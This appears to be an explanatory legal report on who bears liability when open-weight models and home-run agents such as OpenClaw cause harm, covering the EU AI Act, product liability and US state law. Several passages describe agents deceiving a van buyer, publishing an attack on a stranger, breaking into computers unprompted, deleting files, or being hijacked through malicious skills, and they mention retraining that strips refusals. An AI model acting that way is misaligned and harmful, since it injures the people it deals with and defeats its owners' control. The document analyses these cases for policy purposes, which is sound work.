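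Supporters of liability shields have better examples than guns. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers all benefited from liability waivers. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits revived research and production. But regulators check vaccines before they go on sale, and a federal programme funded by a small tax on each dose compensates people injured by routine vaccines. Gun makers got their shield without a compensation fund, and the federal consumer safety agency has no authority over gun design. Victims therefore bear much of the cost when the criminal can't pay.

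A liability shield also removes a source of information about dangerous products. Ramakrishnan notes that lawsuits have exposed such products and prompted car recalls. Lawmakers can later expand a shield. A discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), for example, would clarify the "broad scope" of gun makers' immunity and order courts to dismiss pending cases.

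AI developers' protection from liability could depend on how dangerous their models are. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal to give developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, broad protection when other people misuse them. The developer of a model with dangerous biological abilities would be protected only after meeting certain conditions, such as passing an outside test before release. Most open-weight developers would still be protected.

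### Would liability end volunteer work?

Open-source developers object that liability would drive away the people who write and maintain free software. Choi cites a count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects had only one maintainer. These volunteers usually earn nothing from their work and can't see who uses it. Their licences state that the software comes "as is". If developers could lose their houses for publishing a skill, they would have good reason to stop publishing and abandon their software, which would then get no security fixes.

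Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that good intentions don't normally excuse carelessness. Charities are no longer generally immune from lawsuits, and people who give away food or blood can still owe a duty of care, although many laws limit it. Choi extends this argument to AI models. Choi also thinks the main problem with free software is now too much poor code, so discouraging casual contributors could be a benefit.

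Holding open-source developers liable, as Choi supports, is risky. In the XZ Utils case, which Choi describes, attackers spent years gaining control of a compression tool used on hundreds of millions of computers by pressing its only maintainer, an unpaid hobbyist, to hand it over. Fear of lawsuits might have made that maintainer hand it over sooner. Few scholars share Choi's view, and a review of legal scholarship found no article that supported including open-source developers in a software liability scheme.

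Treating volunteers and businesses differently would be fairer. Volunteers could be liable only for gross negligence, such as ignoring an obvious danger, an option Choi considers. This would protect someone who wrote a bad selling skill, but not someone who secretly designed one to steal. The companies that publish the largest open-weight models aren't volunteers, even if they give the weights away for free, and many hosting sites are businesses too.

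Responsibility is hardest to assign to people who modify models to remove refusals. They do this deliberately, but the modified models also have legitimate uses. An uploader who advertises a model as suitable for scams is more to blame than one who shares it with researchers. Tse and colleagues, writing partly on behalf of an open-weight developer, leave open how to deal with people who modify models for harmful purposes after release.

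### Misuse, carelessness and hijacking

The most reasonable division of responsibility depends on which version of the van fraud took place.

| What happened | Main responsibility | Others who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Owner | An installer who knew of the plan |
| Carelessness | Installer, with the owner returning the money | The framework author, for leaving approval off by default |
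| Hijacking | Skill author | A hosting site that ignored reports, or a framework author who left a known flaw unfixed |

A court needs the agent's records to tell these cases apart. Yao suggests asking whether the owner set a goal, whether the harmful step served that goal, whether that step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. The log of the van sale could show whether the lie came from the owner, the skill or the model.

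Yao would let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging. This works well for a company that hosts an agent, but badly for OpenClaw on a home computer, where the session records are files under the owner's control. A dishonest owner could delete them, while the retired driver might replace the computer and lose them without knowing they existed. It would be fairer to hold missing records against an owner only if the owner deleted them on purpose, and against a commercial supplier if its default settings didn't keep them.

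### When the owner is missing or can't pay

Sometimes the victim can't find an agent's owner. Shambaugh, the target of an attack by the AI agent MJ Rathbun, told the Casualty Actuarial Society that identifying its owner would have required a court order for GitHub's records, then another for the email provider's. An owner who runs the model locally has no account with a model company to trace.

The victim will then look for someone who can be found and can pay. Suppose a court in the hijacked case assigns 60% of the blame for the buyer's $8,000 loss to the skill author, 25% to the installer and 15% to the hosting site, and only the site can pay. If each party owes only its own share, the buyer gets $1,200. Under joint and several liability, the buyer can collect the full $8,000 from the site, which can try to recover the other parties' shares from them. This protects the buyer, but makes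 the site pay for strangers' crimes because it is the only party with money.

Insurance could spread the cost. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a scheme in which every agent must have liability insurance. The insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. At the rate assumed above, cover would cost $8 a year plus administration, and insurers could offer discounts to owners who keep approval on. But nobody knows the real rate of such frauds, and Shambaugh points out that insurers can't easily price the risk until the law settles who is responsible. Fraudsters would also ignore a requirement to insure, and it would be hard to enforce on a home computer.

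A compensation fund can help victims even when the owner is uninsured or unknown. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from motor insurers to pay victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. If 300,000 agents caused fraud at the same rate, a similar fund would need $2.4 million a year. It is hard to decide who should contribute. A charge on hosted subscriptions would be easy to collect, but people who run free models locally would pay nothing. Gamers would pay most of a charge on graphics cards.

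General taxation would avoid both problems but may be unfair, because someone cheated by a human van seller usually gets no public money. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public compensation scheme, but doubts that it should cover only injuries caused by AI or require victims to win a lawsuit first. A narrower fund for victims who can't identify the responsible owner would be easier to justify. The fund should still pursue anyone at fault it can find, because otherwise installers and hosting sites would have less reason to take care.

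## What the law says about open models and personal agents

As of December 2026, most AI laws regulate the companies that develop large models. People who run an agent at home are still mainly subject to older laws on negligence, fraud and hacking.

### The EU's duties for model developers

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters, and almost any model that can run an agent is larger.

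Developers have stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group, though the developer can contest it. The table combines the duties in *Article 53*, from the European Commission's online text of the Act, with those in neighbouring articles.

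| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical records for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for serious risks and reducing them | No | No | Yes |
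| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption mostly reduces paperwork. It doesn't remove any duty to test for misuse, because developers of ordinary models have no such duty. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences that ban commercial use or make very large users apply for separate permission, but they allow developers to prohibit uses that would seriously endanger the public.

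Most models that fit on a gaming graphics card are probably below the systemic-risk threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, that is

6 × 27,000,000,000 × 30,000,000,000,000 = about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

or half the threshold. The Commission can add a smaller model to the list, but only if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it expects that standard to rise. Suppose a home-sized model matched Claude Mythos Preview in 2027. It might escape the stricter duties because the frontier had moved on, even though it could do as much damage as Mythos could in 2026.

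The stricter duties last as long as the model is in use, which makes them hard to carry out for open-weight models that the developer can't recall.

### Who answers for an altered model

Someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission (2025) asks whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In the example above, a third is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Retraining that model on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing would take

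6 × 27,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

one-millionth of the threshold.

Removing a model's refusals can make it much more dangerous but takes almost no computing power, so computing power is a poor guide to this kind of change. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that someone who removes refusals has significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But a hobbyist who shares a modified copy for free may be outside the Act, because it covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The site that hosts the copy isn't responsible as its provider either.

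If a model is in the stricter category, its original developer may still have to plan for small changes, including the removal of refusals. The Commission chose the one-third test because developers can't reasonably foresee how very large changes will affect systemic risk, which implies that they should foresee the effects of small ones.

### Owners and open-source agents under the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots and agents. *Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a business user. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules.

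Those transparency rules have applied since August 2026. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that developers of systems that talk to people must build in a notice telling them they are dealing with an AI. OpenClaw could fall under this rule, since its agents write to strangers. A private owner who turned the notice off would probably not break the Act.

The Act's newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Open-source systems are not exempt. Offenders who run an image generator at home are more likely to face prosecution under ordinary criminal law, which already bans child sexual abuse images.

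On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that the first request concerned systemic risk. The Commission didn't publish a full list of recipients, so it is unclear how many of them develop open-weight models.

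### Compensation for defective software

A second EU law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the previous rules, from 1985, still govern older products. Under the new directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

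The directive counts software as a product, explicitly including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's computer or in a data centre. It treats bare source code as information, which it does not count as a product. Courts may have to decide whether a file of model weights is more like software or bare source code.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how these limits apply to harms an agent might cause, assuming the agent was defective and a business supplied it.

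| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lies about a camper van and the buyer overpays by $8,000 | No | The loss is purely financial |
| It permanently deletes family photos | Yes | The directive covers loss of private data |
| It deletes a mailbox that the owner also uses for work | No | Any professional use of the data rules out a claim |
| It publishes a false attack on a stranger | Usually not | Damage to reputation isn't covered, but a medically recognised psychological injury is |
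| It leaks private messages | No | The directive leaves privacy to other laws |
| A hacker uses it to turn off a heating system, and someone is injured | Yes | The hacker's role doesn't reduce the supplier's liability |

The typical harms from personal agents, such as fraud, leaks and insults, are therefore mostly outside the directive. Victims can still sue under national laws on contracts, negligence, defamation or data protection.

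In the cases it does cover, the directive makes claims about complex software easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely. A victim who neglected to install a security fix may receive less compensation.

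The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a skill on ClawHub is normally not liable under it. If a company builds that skill into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the skill's defects. Companies that publish free weights to attract customers to a paid service might also be liable, because the directive covers commercial supply even when the product is free.

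Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act, the directive sets no computing threshold. Where product-safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also makes the product more hazardous. So if a developer's risk assessment predicted that people would remove a model's refusals, a business that sold a modified copy could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial.

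### How American law applies to owners

In the United States, an owner's liability for an agent depends mostly on state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. A victim would have to show that a careful owner would have acted differently, perhaps by requiring approval for payments, and that this would have prevented the harm. An owner who told the agent to lie could also be liable for deceit under a separate rule, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the van buyer would probably do better to sue over the contract or the false statement.

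The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some AI developers had tried to use this defence, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

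Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

AB 316 doesn't make owners automatically liable, because they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The retired driver who sold the van couldn't defend himself by saying that the agent lied on its own initiative, but he could argue that he had no reason to expect the lie, and that the installer had chosen a model without refusals and left the approval prompts off.

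Companies that supply AI also face product-liability claims. In most states, a business that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, a rule called strict liability, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot app a 14-year-old had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The ruling is of limited help to people harmed by free software, because strict liability usually applies only to commercial sellers.

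The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, including through an agent. A careless owner whose agent breaks in unprompted has a much better defence, because the owner didn't intend the access, though the company it broke into might still sue for negligence. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the outsider has committed the crime.

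The law is less clear when an agent's owner lets it use their account on a site that forbids agents. Amazon raised this issue in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts.

### American rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about a new model before deploying it and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 counts letting others copy and modify a model as deployment, so publishing weights appears to trigger these duties. The 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was trained with about a twentieth of the threshold number of operations. People who only download a model have no duties under the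 law.

According to 虎嗅网, SB 53 counts computing used for later retraining, and a frontier-model act in Illinois also regulates development, but the main disclosure duties begin at deployment. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress has considered wider rules. The AI LEAD Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

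The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six American companies signed it, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all published open-weight models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of the three restricts the release of weights. The Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models did not sign. The US government is considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

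### China and Singapore

On 5 February 2026, China's industry ministry said that some OpenClaw installations with default or faulty settings were highly vulnerable to attacks and leaks. About a month later, an account linked to the state secrets administration urged government agencies to use extreme caution, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

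Some local governments were more enthusiastic. Around the same time, a district of Shenzhen proposed awards of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for developers who contributed important code.

The warnings to government agencies don't bind private owners. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to those who offer services to the public, so they don't cover a person who runs a model at home for their own use. Tse and colleagues cite non-binding recommendations from TC260, a national standards body, that developers and open-source communities agree on clearer rules about disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties.

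Singapore has also chosen guidance. IMDA published its advice on OpenClaw on 14 May 2026 as an example of how to apply the country's framework for AI agents. IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything, and having an off switch that the agent can't disable. It also recommends that owners test their safeguards, for instance by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it waits for approval before deleting files.

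Voluntary advice can still matter in a negligence case, because it helps show what a careful person would have done. Some of IMDA's measures, such as sending all the agent's internet traffic through a filter, are too difficult for most beginners, so it would be more reasonable to expect them of a business or a paid installer than of someone like the retired driver.

### The rules of hosting sites

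EU law generally protects a hosting site from liability for users' uploads until it learns that something is illegal, after which it must act promptly. The Product Liability Directive adds little liability for free downloads. It can make a shopping platform pay for a defective product, but only if the platform appears to be the supplier and fails to identify the real one within a month of being asked. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites from many claims over what users post, but it is uncertain whether this would cover harm done by a program or a model.

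Sites can set stricter rules than the law does. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits illegal material, sexual content involving children and sexual content made without consent. It still hosts thousands of models openly labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", so in practice it doesn't treat removing a model's refusals as a violation.

ClawHub tightened its checks after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills. In February 2026, it began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that looks for known malware, and hiding those that several users had reported. Three months later, IMDA still warned that skills in public catalogues may not be rigorously vetted. It advises owners to avoid skills that request more permissions than their purpose requires, and to choose ones with a known publisher and public source code, although a beginner who could check the publisher's name probably couldn't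 check the code.

### Where a victim may have no claim

These laws do little for a victim if nobody can identify the owner. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and then seek court orders for account records, as Shambaugh would have had to do. For someone who lost a few thousand dollars, this could easily cost more than the loss.

Foreign developers are easier to identify but may be hard to sue. The AI Act applies to them, but if their open-source models are exempt, they don't have to appoint a representative in the EU, whom a victim might otherwise have sued. The Product Liability Directive allows claims against an importer instead, but there may be no importer when someone downloads weights directly from a foreign company. An American court would first have to decide whether it had authority over the foreign company, and the victim might then struggle to collect any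 money.

The largest gap in the EU's new compensation directive is harm caused by volunteers' software. Suppose a free skill, running on a free framework with a hobbyist's modified model, deletes a family's photos. If none of the three was part of a commercial activity, the family can't claim under the directive and must prove under national law that someone was careless. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for people left without a claim, but the directive doesn't require them to.

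The family's position might be better if they had paid someone to set up the agent. An installer who put the parts together and sold the result could count as the manufacturer of a finished product, and would then be liable for defects in the free parts too. But the directive doesn't cover services, and the installer could argue that the family had paid only for help with the setup.
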